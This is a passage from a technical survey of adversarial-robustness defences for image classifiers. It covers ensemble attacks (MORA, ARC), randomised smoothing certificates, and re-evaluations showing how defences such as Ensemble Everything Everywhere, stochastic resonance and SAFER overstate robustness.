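where s_y is the member's probability for the correct class and s_j its highest probability for a wrong one. Once the member is wrong, MORA sets its weight to zero and turns to the others. Suppose one member gives cat 0.98 and dog 0.02, and another gives cat 0.55 and dog 0.45. Leaving out the factor 1/M, their weights are 0.039 and 0.495, so the attack puts about 13 times as much weight on the member that is close to changing its answer.

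The attack then climbs the loss

$$\mathrm{CE}\Big(\beta\,\mathrm{norm}\big(\textstyle\sum_m \lambda_m z^m\big) + (1-\beta)\,\mathrm{norm}(z^E),\; y\Big)$$

Here z stands for raw scores, and "norm" divides them by the margin of the correct class so that high confidence can't flatten the loss. The first term uses the members' own scores instead of the averaged probabilities. The constant β balances this term against the ensemble's output, and MORA tries five values of β from 0 to 1.

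The table shows results for ensembles of small ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10. The perturbation limit was only 0.01, or about 2.5/255, because most of these ensembles had no standard adversarial training and would have little robustness at 8/255. All figures are percentages for ensembles that average their members' probabilities.

| Defence | Members | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy first reported | AutoAttack | MORA |
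|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 3 | 92.88 | 29.12 | 0.98 | 0.34 |
| ADP | 8 | 93.48 | 20.20 | 3.94 | 1.32 |
| GAL | 3 | 89.41 | 19.48 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| GAL | 8 | 92.45 | 56.31 | 37.46 | 27.44 |
| TRS | 3 | 70.02 | 19.71 | 8.46 | 7.60 |
| TRS | 8 | 73.01 | 23.64 | 16.51 | 15.64 |
| DVERGE | 3 | 91.99 | 47.42 | 30.58 | 25.26 |
| DVERGE | 8 | 91.65 | 59.63 | 56.71 | 55.57 |

(Yu and colleagues trained the TRS networks themselves because no finished ones were available.)

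The verdict on all four is "lowered", though by very different amounts. ADP lost nearly all its robust accuracy, and AutoAttack alone was enough to show this. Tramèr and colleagues had already circumvented ADP in 2020. MORA made the biggest difference on GAL with eight members, lowering its robust accuracy ten points further than AutoAttack did. DVERGE with eight members lost only four points, but that result applies to a very small perturbation limit. At a limit of 0.02, or about 5/255, MORA left most of the ensembles with zero or near-zero robust accuracy.

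A comparison of ways to combine the same networks confirms that averaging their probabilities can hinder an attack without making the ensemble more robust. Under PGD, the eight-member ADP ensemble classified 9.22% of images correctly when it averaged probabilities and 3.57% when it averaged raw scores. Under MORA, a stronger attack, the figures were 1.32% and 1.93%.

Majority voting was usually the least robust way to combine the networks' outputs, even though an attacker has to fool at least half the members. For five DVERGE networks, accuracy under the MORA attack was 34.46% with voting, 39.50% with averaged probabilities and 49.59% with averaged raw scores. Yu and colleagues don't explain this order. Perhaps raw scores work better because a member that is still far from changing its answer can outweigh several that have only just changed theirs, whereas a vote counts them all equally.

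### Adversarially trained ensembles

Ensembles first attracted interest as a way to avoid the cost of adversarial training, and MORA's results largely end that hope. Members can also go through adversarial training themselves. Yu and colleagues attacked DVERGE ensembles of this kind at a limit of 0.03, slightly below 8/255:

| Members | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack | MORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.78 | 42.70 | 42.65 |
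| 5 | 86.09 | 40.85 | 40.75 |
| 8 | 86.69 | 39.40 | 39.35 |

AutoAttack and MORA now agree almost exactly, so these figures are much more trustworthy. They also show that robust accuracy falls as the ensemble grows. Yu and colleagues conclude that larger ensembles can harm robustness, but clean accuracy rose by 2.9 points while robust accuracy fell by 3.3, which looks more like a trade-off between the two. Eight networks also need eight times the computation of one for every image, whereas lowering β in TRADES trades robust accuracy for clean accuracy in a single network without that extra computation.

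iGAT's figures also seem to depend mostly on adversarial training. Deng and Mu combined eight ResNet-20s and tested them at 8/255. Their versions of ADP and GAL had a robust accuracy of about 36% under AutoAttack even before iGAT, far above what MORA left of the originals at a smaller limit. Their clean accuracy was also more than ten points lower, which is typical of adversarially trained networks.

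On CIFAR-10, iGAT raised ADP's robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 35.53% to 40.36%, and that of the three other methods by 0.1 to 1.8 points. On CIFAR-100, one method lost more than a point. The "up to 17%" in the abstract is ADP's relative gain under PGD, from 39.63% to 46.27%. No outside group has tested iGAT, but its figures will probably hold up fairly well, since AutoAttack was almost as strong as MORA against adversarially trained DVERGE.

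One larger network might do better than an ensemble with the same computation, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Deng and Mu include such a network in their main comparisons. As a rough check, Dbouk and Shanbhag's *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reports 45.66% accuracy for a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 under PGD at 8/255, almost the same as iGAT's best result with eight networks. The training and attack settings differed, and the single network may have been less accurate on unaltered images, so this doesn't prove that the other seven networks added no robustness, but the ensemble's advantage still needs to be shown.

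Deng and Mu prove that, under certain assumptions, the average of two networks makes fewer errors than a single network on pairs of images that lie close together but belong to different classes. One assumption is that each network classifies one image of a pair confidently and gets the other wrong with a probability of at least 42.5%. The proof compares two networks with one of the same kind, which uses half the computation. The proof also applies only to errors on a fixed set of images, not to images an attacker chooses after examining both networks.

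### Choosing a member at random

An ensemble can avoid the extra computation by picking one member at random for each input. The attacker knows all the members and the probabilities αᵢ of choosing them, but not which one will answer. On an altered image, the expected accuracy is

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i\,\mathbb{1}\{\text{member } i \text{ is right}\}$$

Choosing between classifiers at random can help in principle. For example, a defence might use one of two linear classifiers, each with probability one half, against an attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 1. If moving an image 0.8 to the right fools the first and moving it 0.8 upwards fools the second, neither classifier alone is robust on that image. Making both moves would take a combined ℓ2 distance of 1.13, which exceeds the limit, so the random choice is still right half the time.

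The same example shows how a test can overstate robustness. The usual attack on a randomised defence follows the average of the members' gradients, which here points diagonally. When the attack reaches the limit, it has moved 0.71 to the right and 0.71 upwards without fooling either classifier. The tester would report a robust accuracy of 100% when the true figure is 50%. Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that for linear classifiers, each step of such an attack targets an invented classifier that may not be in the ensemble.

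Their alternative, ARC, deals with the members one at a time:

1. Start with the member that is most likely to be chosen.
2. Treat it as linear near the current image, and find the closest point at which its answer would change.
3. Add enough movement in that direction to the change made so far to fool this member, if its boundary is within reach, and scale the total back to the permitted size.
4. Keep the new change only if the expected accuracy L does not rise.
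5. Go on to the next member. For deep networks, repeat the whole round many times with small steps.

For ensembles of two-class linear classifiers, ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists and every member classifies the original input correctly. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, where ARC relies on the linear approximation.

Dbouk and Shanbhag used ARC on a defence called boosted adversarial training (BAT, 2020). BAT trains one network adversarially, then trains a second on adversarial examples made for the first. The system uses the first network about 90% of the time. The BAT paper had reported a gain of about 15 points over a single network. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, in per cent.

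| Architecture | First network alone, PGD | Random choice, average-gradient PGD | Random choice, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.66 | 61.10 | 40.71 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.23 | 59.27 | 44.59 |
| VGG-16 | 49.02 | 57.82 | 42.93 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.73 | 61.61 | 47.43 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.88 | 63.86 | 48.65 |

Only one network runs for each input, so the comparison is at equal compute, and the single network does better in every row. The figures look close to what they would be if the second network were always wrong under attack. For ResNet-20, 90% of 45.66 is 41.1, close to ARC's 40.71.

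PGD may be a weaker attack on the single network than ARC is on the ensemble, which would make the figures in the first column too high. To check this, Dbouk and Shanbhag varied the probability of choosing each network and attacked with ARC each time. In every test, accuracy was highest when the system used only the first network, so BAT's figures are revised downwards.

More random restarts would not have exposed the problem. Ten restarts raised the ResNet-20 ensemble's apparent robust accuracy from 61.10% to 62.95%, because the attack found input changes that had a higher average loss but fooled fewer members.

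Results with ARC also show that attacking networks separately can give a misleading measure of how correlated their weaknesses are. Dbouk and Shanbhag took three DVERGE networks and made adversarial examples for each. Each network was wrong on all of its own examples but right on about 87% of those made for the others. If an attacker could do no better, choosing one of the three networks at random would give 58% accuracy. With perturbations of up to 8/255, PGD on the average gradient reduced the accuracy of this random choice to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%.

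### What the 90.8% ensemble gained from randomness

Boytsov and colleagues' deliberately fragile ensemble also chose among its three members at random. Their other tests help separate the effect of random choice from the effect of the denoiser in front of each classifier. In the table, "gradient attacks" are those in AutoAttack, and the adaptive attack makes adversarial examples on the classifier without its denoiser. The figures are percentages of 500 CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly.

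| System | After gradient attacks | After Square Attack as well | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with a denoiser | 92.4 | 41.0 | 15.2 |
| Random choice among three | 92.4 | 90.8 | 18.2 |

The denoiser alone stopped the gradient attacks. Choosing a member at random mainly stopped Square Attack, which compares the model's outputs before and after each small change. These comparisons become unreliable when the outputs come from different members. Against the adaptive attack, random selection gained at most three points, which is within the margin of error.

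AutoAttack worked well on random ensembles without denoisers. Boytsov and colleagues adversarially trained three networks, two convolutional and one a vision transformer. When they attacked each network separately with PGD, average accuracy was 52%. Accuracy was 64% when they used plain PGD on the random ensemble, which made the ensemble look more robust than its members, but only 47% under AutoAttack's randomised version. A single change to each image, shared by all three networks, therefore did at least as much damage as PGD's separate changes for each network. The networks' failures were about as correlated as they could be, despite the different architectures.

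### Mixing different kinds of defence

Ensemble members that differ more might still fail on different inputs. In computer security, some ensembles combine neural networks with decision trees, which have no gradients for an attacker to follow. Zhang, Liu and Dong (2024) tested these and simpler ensembles in *CARE*, using 15 attacks and five datasets covering malware, network intrusions and spam. They found that combining models did not reliably increase robustness against adaptive attackers. They propose a form of adversarial training that covers several attacks at once and adjusts the weight given to each, but only they have tested it.

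*Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning* (Mahmood, Rathbun and colleagues, 2025) combines existing defences without retraining them. The eight defences it uses for CIFAR-10 are an adversarially trained WideResNet from Wang and colleagues, two networks trained with another kind of adversarial training, two spiking networks and three defences that transform the image before classifying it. Adversarial examples made for one defence often failed to fool the others. For instance, the two networks trained with the other kind of adversarial training each correctly classified more than 99% of the examples made for one of the random-transformation defences.

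Mahmood and colleagues treat the choice of members as a game. They fill a table R with the accuracy of each possible group of defences against each attack on a list. The defender chooses a group at random with probabilities λ_D and the attacker chooses an attack with probabilities λ_A. The defender wants the highest accuracy that the attacker can't push lower:

$$\max_{\lambda_D}\,\min_{\lambda_A}\;\lambda_D^{\top}R\,\lambda_A$$

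Suppose defence A has an accuracy of 20% against one attack and 90% against another, while defence B has 80% and 30%. An attacker can reduce A alone to 20% and B alone to 30%. A defender who uses A 42% of the time and B 58% of the time gets 55% against either attack. Linear programming can find the best mix when there are more defences or attacks.

The paper's main gains are 18 percentage points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 27 on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 70% for the best single member, the WideResNet, to 88%, while clean accuracy fell by 7.2 points. These gains are for a version of the ensemble that can refuse to classify an image. When no class has more votes than every other, it labels the image as adversarial, which counts as a success for the defender. The WideResNet could not refuse. On Tiny-ImageNet, the average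 of clean and robust accuracy was 47.25% for the WideResNet, 49.30% for the best vote without refusal and 56.60% for the best vote with it, so most of the gain came from the option to refuse.

Adding members did not by itself improve robustness. An equal vote of all eight defences on CIFAR-10 had a robust accuracy of about 58%, twelve percentage points below the WideResNet alone.

The headline gains also assume an attacker who chooses an attack from the list without checking which one works on each image. Mahmood and colleagues then tested a stronger attacker who knows the defender's probabilities and picks the best attack for each image. Against this attacker, the average of clean and robust accuracy for the version with refusal fell from 88.55% to 76% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.60% to 46.75% on Tiny-ImageNet. They left single networks out of this comparison, arguing that researchers don't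 usually test those against such an attacker, but AutoAttack does score single networks this way. Under AutoAttack, Wang and colleagues' largest CIFAR-10 network averages 82% across clean and robust accuracy. The attacks and test images differ, and this network is larger than the one in the mixture, but it works alone and never refuses to answer.

No outside group has tested the 18- and 27-point gains, and there is good reason to expect them to shrink further. Mahmood and colleagues used 64 attacks on CIFAR-10, but each targeted one defence or a pair, because their method for attacking several at once does not scale well beyond two. An attacker with full knowledge of the system would search for changes that work against all eight members together. They measured the final accuracy on 200 images per attack.

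## Votes over many versions of one input

A defender can also hold a vote with a single network by giving it many altered versions of the same input. These may have random noise added, or be shifted, blurred or shrunk. An attacker tunes a change to one exact image, and the defender hopes it will lose its effect on most of the altered versions. One such method, randomised smoothing, comes with a proof that no attack within a certain distance can change the result of the vote. The others have no such proof and have only been tested against particular attacks. Two of them lost most of their accuracy once an attack took the voting into account.

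### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to the input, classifies the noisy copy, and repeats this many times. The class with the most votes is the answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, write the resulting classifier g in terms of an underlying network f:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_{c}\; P\big(f(x+\eta)=c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

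Here η is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, noise with σ = 0.25 changes a typical value by about 64 brightness levels, far more than any attack in the earlier sections could. The network therefore has to be trained on noisy images too, or its votes on the noisy copies would be close to useless.

Suppose the winning class gets at least a share pA of the votes. Then no change with an ℓ2 size below

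$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$$

can alter the answer. Φ⁻¹(pA) is the point on a standard normal distribution that has a share pA of the distribution below it. For σ = 0.25 and pA = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.32. On a CIFAR-10 image, that would let an attacker move a single value by 82 brightness levels, or all 3,072 values by about 1.5 levels each.

This formula assumes the worst about the other classes, namely that all the remaining votes go to one rival. If the strongest rival has at most a share pB, the radius is

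$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

which gives 0.37 instead of 0.32 when pB is only 0.05.

### Why the proof stops at that radius

Moving the image also moves the whole cloud of noisy copies around it. After a small move the two clouds still largely overlap, so the votes can change only gradually. To find out how fast, Cohen and colleagues considered every possible classifier that gives the winning class a share pA at the original image, and looked for the one that loses the most votes when the image moves by δ. It turns out to be a classifier with a flat boundary at right angles to δ. After the move, the winning class keeps this share of its votes:

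$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With the numbers above, a move of 0.2 lowers the share from 90% to 68%. A move of 0.32 lowers it to 50%, and a move of 0.4 lowers it to 38%, so the class loses the vote. Every other classifier with the same votes at the original image keeps at least these shares after the same moves. This includes the real network, about which the proof assumes nothing.

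The formula contains only the length of δ because Gaussian noise spreads equally in every direction, so the guarantee holds for the ℓ2 norm. Cohen and colleagues also proved that vote shares alone cannot guarantee a radius larger than R, because for every change longer than R, some classifier with the same vote shares changes its answer. A particular network may well withstand larger changes, but nobody can show that by counting its votes.

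Under the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, a change to a CIFAR-10 image can have an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, more than five times the certified radius of 0.32 in the example. A smoothed classifier with that radius therefore has no guarantee against most of the attacks used in RobustBench's main table.

### The cost of a certificate

Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

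1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class.
2. Classify 100,000 fresh copies and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound pA from the count that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If pA is above one half, return the class and its radius. Otherwise, abstain.

Step 2 uses fresh copies so that the choice of class doesn't bias the count. It uses many copies because a small sample supports only a weak bound. To establish pA = 0.9, the class needs about 90,300 votes from 100,000 copies, but 99 votes if there are only 100 copies. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies gives a radius of only about 3.8σ, or 0.95 at σ = 0.25, so the sample size alone would keep the certificate below 1.74.

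Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took 15 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and one ImageNet image took 110 seconds. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500 ImageNet images. Predicting a class without a radius is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, and the classifier abstained on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies it abstained on 1%. An attacker can try to force abstentions by looking for a change within the certified radius that brings the vote close to a tie. The smoothed classifier's true answer stays correct, but the sampled vote will often be so close that the classifier abstains.

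These were the results on ImageNet. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the one in that row.

| Noise σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

More noise extends the radius but also hides more of the picture, so accuracy falls. Larger images can take more noise before their content disappears. The figures date from 2019, and researchers have since tried to raise them, for example by denoising each copy before the network votes on it. Apart from the 0.1% chance of an unlucky sample for each image, a better attack cannot lower these figures, whereas it can lower any robust accuracy in the earlier sections.

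### Certifying an ensemble

Since the proof assumes nothing about f, f may itself be an ensemble. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) extends randomised smoothing to this case. Each member is trained with a different amount of Gaussian noise and a different temperature, a number that divides the logits and so controls how confident the member is. The method then adds noise to the logits and combines the members with one of two voting rules. On MNIST (a set of handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, the paper reports higher certified accuracy on average than the methods it compares against, larger certified radii, and fewer adversarial examples that transfer between members.

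The two halves of CEAR need different kinds of checking. Its certificates depend on the proof and the sampling, so an outsider would check those rather than run an attack. Every member of the ensemble has to classify every noisy copy, which multiplies the running time of an already slow procedure by the number of members.

Sadig and colleagues also describe the varied noise and temperatures as a way to obfuscate gradients and logits, and so to resist stronger gradient attacks. Beyond the certified radius, what they describe is gradient masking, and Athalye and colleagues showed in 2018 how often such resistance disappears. Any claim of robustness beyond the certificate is untested.

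### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) combined three ideas into a much faster defence in *Ensemble everything everywhere*. The defence attracted attention that year because it seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training.

The defence makes four versions of each image, at 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels across, and scales them all back to the same size. Each version gets random noise, a shift of up to three pixels, and small changes of contrast and colour. The network receives all four versions together as one image with twelve colour channels instead of three, so it needs only one pass. The design is inspired by human vision, in which the eye moves constantly and sees most of a scene blurred.

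A network's intermediate layers can also supply votes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a ResNet152, a deep image classifier, and trained a simple linear classifier on the output of each layer. When they attacked the network's final answer with changes of up to 8/255, only the last few layers switched to the wrong class, while the earlier layers mostly still predicted the original one. Attacks on an early layer likewise left the later ones largely unaffected. They therefore combined the layers' predictions by vote, and call the result a self-ensemble.

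This evidence is limited because each attack was designed to mislead only one layer. The DVERGE networks in the previous section looked just as independent until Dbouk and Shanbhag attacked them together.

### The CrossMax rule

Averaging the layers' logits would let one very confident layer decide the result. Fort and Lakshminarayanan replace the average with a rule called CrossMax. They took the idea from the Vickrey auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. For a table of logits with one row per predictor and one column per class, the rule works as follows:

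1. In each row, subtract the largest value, so that every predictor's favourite class scores 0.
2. In each column, subtract the largest value, so that the best score for every class is 0.
3. For each class, take the median of its column. For a self-ensemble, take the third-highest value instead, because the early layers are less accurate.
4. Choose the class with the highest result.

In this example, three predictors classify an image of a cat, and an attacker has made one of them extremely confident that the image shows a dog. Each cell gives the raw logit and then the value after both subtractions.

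| Predictor | Cat | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 → 0 | 1 → −3 | 0 → −1 |
| 2 | 3 → 0 | 2 → −1 | 0 → 0 |
| 3 (attacked) | 0 → −12 | 12 → 0 | 1 → −8 |
| Average of raw logits | 2.33 | 5.00 | 0.33 |
| CrossMax (median) | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The average gives dog, and CrossMax gives cat. To change the CrossMax result, the attacker has to make a second predictor score dog above cat. If predictor 2 gave cat 2 and dog 3, CrossMax would also output dog.

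The example also shows why the rule obstructs a gradient attack. Raising the third predictor's dog logit from 12 to 13 changes none of the medians, so the gradient for that logit is zero. The result depends on only a few entries of the table at a time, and which entries matter changes abruptly as the attack proceeds.

In a test with ten ordinary ResNet-18 networks and adversarial changes of up to 4/255, CrossMax classified 22% of images correctly. Accuracy was 4% with neither subtraction or only the one across each row, and 0% with only the one down each column or with both in the opposite order. The networks were the same throughout, so the way their outputs were combined either made them several times more robust or made the same weaknesses harder to find.

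### What the defence claimed

The strongest version combines three self-ensembles, again with CrossMax. The robust accuracies below are for AutoAttack's randomised mode at 8/255. The last column gives the RobustBench leader that Fort and Lakshminarayanan used for comparison.

| Benchmark | Adversarial training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | RobustBench leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 90.20% | 71.88% | 73.71% |
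| CIFAR-10 | light | 87.00% | 78.13% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 67.71% | 48.16% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | light | 61.17% | 51.28% | 42.67% |

The CIFAR-10 figures come from 128 test images, so their margin of error is seven or eight points either way. The lead of 78.13% over 73.71% is within that margin. The CIFAR-100 figures come from 512 test images.

Randomness makes robust accuracy hard to define for this defence. Fort and Lakshminarayanan also report accuracy after each attack in AutoAttack. For a ResNet-18 they trained from scratch, accuracy after the last attack is 44.53%, while the headline figure is 64.06%. The headline figure probably comes from passing the finished adversarial images through the network again with new noise, which made some previously successful attacks fail.

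Another of their arguments persuaded many people. When they ran an attack without limit from a blank image towards a chosen class, it produced a recognisable picture of that class. Attacks on robust networks often produce recognisable shapes, while attacks on ordinary networks tend to produce what looks like noise. The pictures also suggested that gradients could steer an attack through the whole defence, which seemed to rule out gradient masking.

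### How the figures fell

Two groups attacked the defence independently and then published together. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained it with the official code and got almost the same AutoAttack results as those in the code's documentation.

They then examined the original test before trying to improve on it. They plotted the loss around one image and found a surface full of spikes, on which a gradient attack would easily get stuck. When they fixed the random choices, the surface became much smoother, though a substantial local minimum remained.

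They also ran other researchers' unit test for attacks. The tester replaces the network's last layer and retrains it so that every input has an adversarial example within the limit. An adequate attack should then succeed on every input, but the attack from the original evaluation succeeded on only 60%. Its failures on the real defence were therefore weak evidence of robustness.

The table shows robust accuracy as Zhang and colleagues strengthened their own attack. Each figure is for 100 test images at 8/255, averaged over ten runs because the defence is random.

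| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Adversarial examples transferred from a version without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same with more steps, more EoT samples and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best result for each image, including a second attack | 10.9% | 13.6% |

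Plain PGD already did better than AutoAttack, probably because its 500 steps gave the random errors in the gradient more chance to cancel out. The biggest single drop in accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 came when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with an ordinary average while searching for adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the complete defence. Many of them still worked, so CrossMax had mostly been making adversarial examples harder to find rather than providing real robustness.

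The remaining steps dealt mainly with the noise. Raising the number of EoT draws to 100 helped considerably, but going above 100 did not consistently help. The second attack, a version of APGD, started with a perturbation limit three times the final 8/255 and tightened it during the run, which makes it easier to find a promising direction early. On its own, this attack reached 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100.

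The final figures come from only 100 images and could be off by several points, but that hardly matters after a fall of 51 points. Every technique in the sequence existed before the defence did. Some of the successful changes did look like the target class, but this was not evidence of robustness. An older defence, ME-Net, had already shown that interpretable changes can occur alongside low robustness.

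### A bug, and the models nobody else has

The first version of this re-evaluation was wrong. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the permitted change from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. After ten stages, the total change could be ten times the limit. Fort found the error and is acknowledged in the corrected paper.

The figures above come from the corrected attack, and the conclusion still held after the correction. To guard against a similar error, Zhang and colleagues had the attack save its finished images to disk and wrote a separate script that only tests those images on the original defence. Attack papers seldom include such a check, although a faulty attack can make a sound defence look broken.

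The verdict on the released defence is "lowered", from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100. This verdict does not directly cover the higher figures in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's paper, which come from larger models, longer training and, for the 78.13% and 51.28%, adversarial training. Neither these models nor their training code was public when Zhang and colleagues did their work.

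The adversarially trained variants are therefore untested. They would probably keep more than 11% accuracy under the same attack, because adversarial training itself makes a network somewhat robust. But the claimed 78% on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to hold, because these variants use the same noise and the same CrossMax rule, and light adversarial training had raised the claimed accuracy by only about six points.

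### Stochastic resonance

Another way to vote is to combine the copies halfway through the network instead of at the end. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the image by every whole number of pixels up to d in each direction, which gives (2d+1)² copies, or 49 for d = 3. They run each copy through the early part of the network, shift the resulting features back into place, and average them. The rest of the network then runs once, on the average:

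$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_i\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big)$$

Here g shifts the image, φ is the early part of the network, and A undoes the shift in the features. The name comes from signal processing, where adding small disturbances to a signal and averaging the results can recover detail finer than the measuring device could otherwise record. The method needs no training and can be added to an existing network.

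Its rationale is that an attack disturbs the features differently for each shift, so the disturbances partly cancel. If the N disturbances were uncorrelated, averaging would shrink their typical size by a factor of √N, or seven for 49 copies. Lao and colleagues measured the correlation under an attack that took all the shifts into account, and found average values between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer. For equally strong disturbances with a correlation of c between each pair, the typical size after averaging is

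$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\,c}{N}}$$

of what it was. At c = 0.35 and N = 49, that is 60%, where independence would give 14%. The benefit is real in this calculation but much smaller than the factor of √N suggests, and adding more copies would barely increase it.

The most informative test used an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The attacker ignores the shifts in the third column and follows the gradient through all of them in the last.

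| Attack | Network alone | With shifts, attacker ignores them | With shifts, attacker uses them |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with 100 steps | 46.37% | 55.17% | 52.39% |
| Worst of four attacks for each image | 45.90% | 53.68% | 50.95% |
| AutoAttack | 44.11% | 49.78% | not reported |

Clean accuracy barely changed, at 84.93% compared with 85.02%. The adaptive attack removed about a third of the apparent gain, leaving a gain of five or six percentage points.

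The remaining gain may still be overstated. AutoAttack, without knowledge of the shifts, left fewer images correctly classified than any attack that used them, so the adaptive attacks cannot have been close to the strongest possible. The obvious next test is a version of AutoAttack that accounts for the shifts. It would be easy to run because the method as described makes no random choices and has ordinary gradients throughout.

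Lao and colleagues argue that the memory and time an adaptive attack requires are themselves a protection. Following the gradient through 49 copies of one ImageNet-sized picture took 10.6 gigabytes of memory, against 346 megabytes for the network alone, and a 100-step PGD attack on CIFAR-10 took eight times as long. This argument is weak because an attacker can calculate the averaged features first and then send the gradient back through one copy at a time, which gives exactly the same result with far less memory. The longer running time would not deter many attackers either.

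The baselines also need checking. Lao and colleagues report that the accuracy of a WideResNet-34 trained with TRADES rises from 46.81% to 54.02% under AutoAttack. RobustBench lists a TRADES network of the same depth and width at 53.08% with nothing added. If the two networks are the same, almost all of the seven-point gain comes from a low baseline.

The gains are larger for networks without adversarial training. The accuracy of one such network, an MLP-Mixer, rose from 0.03% to 65.38% under PGD. Lao and colleagues do not report its accuracy against an adaptive attacker, and a perturbation tuned to one exact alignment of the pixels can easily fail after a shift. They also found that the method reduced the errors caused by attacks in tasks such as depth estimation. Nobody else has tested any of these figures, so the verdict is "untested". The most credible part of the claim is the gain of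 a few points on adversarially trained networks.

### SAFER

Some deployed models use test-time adaptation, adjusting their weights to the unlabelled images they receive, for example to cope with drawings after training on photographs. An adversarial example may then both get a wrong label and change the weights in a way that harms predictions on later images. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (Koziak and Guo, 2026) proposes a vote called SAFER to protect such models.

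For every image, SAFER makes four random variants with up to three alterations each, such as rotation, added noise or a change of contrast. At least one alteration must be a blur or another filter that removes fine detail, since attacks often depend on such detail. SAFER then measures how well the network's features for each version, including the original, agree with those for the others. It drops the version that agrees least and weights the rest by their agreement. Suppose the original scores 0.1 and the variants 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. SAFER drops the original and gives the variants weights of 0.25, 0.29, 0.21 and 0.25. It uses the weighted prediction as its answer and as the basis for the next adjustment of the weights.

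Koziak and Guo tested SAFER mainly against an attacker who cannot see the deployed model and prepares adversarial examples on a substitute model. They compared several additions to Tent, a standard adaptation method, on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The figures under attack are for a stream in which every image is adversarial, with a perturbation size of 8/255.

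| Method | Unaltered images | All images attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Tent alone | 85.35% | 27.83% |
| Tent with JPEG compression | 84.59% | 75.82% |
| Tent with a plain average of the versions | 84.34% | 76.78% |
| Tent with SAFER | 84.55% | 79.83% |

SAFER does better, but compressing each image as a JPEG achieves most of the same protection with one version instead of five. The adversarial examples must have been fragile if such a simple step restores 48 points of accuracy, so this is a mild test of any defence. On another dataset, SAFER also lowered accuracy by about five points on some kinds of unaltered image.

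To check that the result did not depend on PGD, Koziak and Guo used AutoAttack, a stronger attack, to make new adversarial examples against the same substitute model. On the paintings in PACS, SAFER's accuracy was 73.31% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under PGD. This adds little evidence, because an attack on the substitute does not search for weaknesses in SAFER.

Their next test did, and they published the result although it was bad for their method. They gave the attacker knowledge of the random alterations and attacked SAFER itself with EoT. With a single random sample per step, accuracy on the paintings fell to between 13% and 18%. With eight samples it was 6% to 7%, not far above the 1% to 2% of Tent alone. (They describe this as a fall from 80–84%. Their main results put SAFER at 72–73% on attacked paintings, and 80–84% is closer to its accuracy on unaltered ones. The collapse is severe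 from either starting point.)

Under this attack, a plain average of the versions did about as badly as an average weighted by agreement, so the weakness comes from relying on random alterations, whatever rule combines the votes. Outsiders have not tested SAFER's figures against prepared adversarial examples, but the figures may well hold for an attacker who knows nothing about the defence. Koziak and Guo claim no more than that, and their own experiment shows that SAFER is not robust to white-box attacks.

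## Cleaning or rejecting inputs before classification

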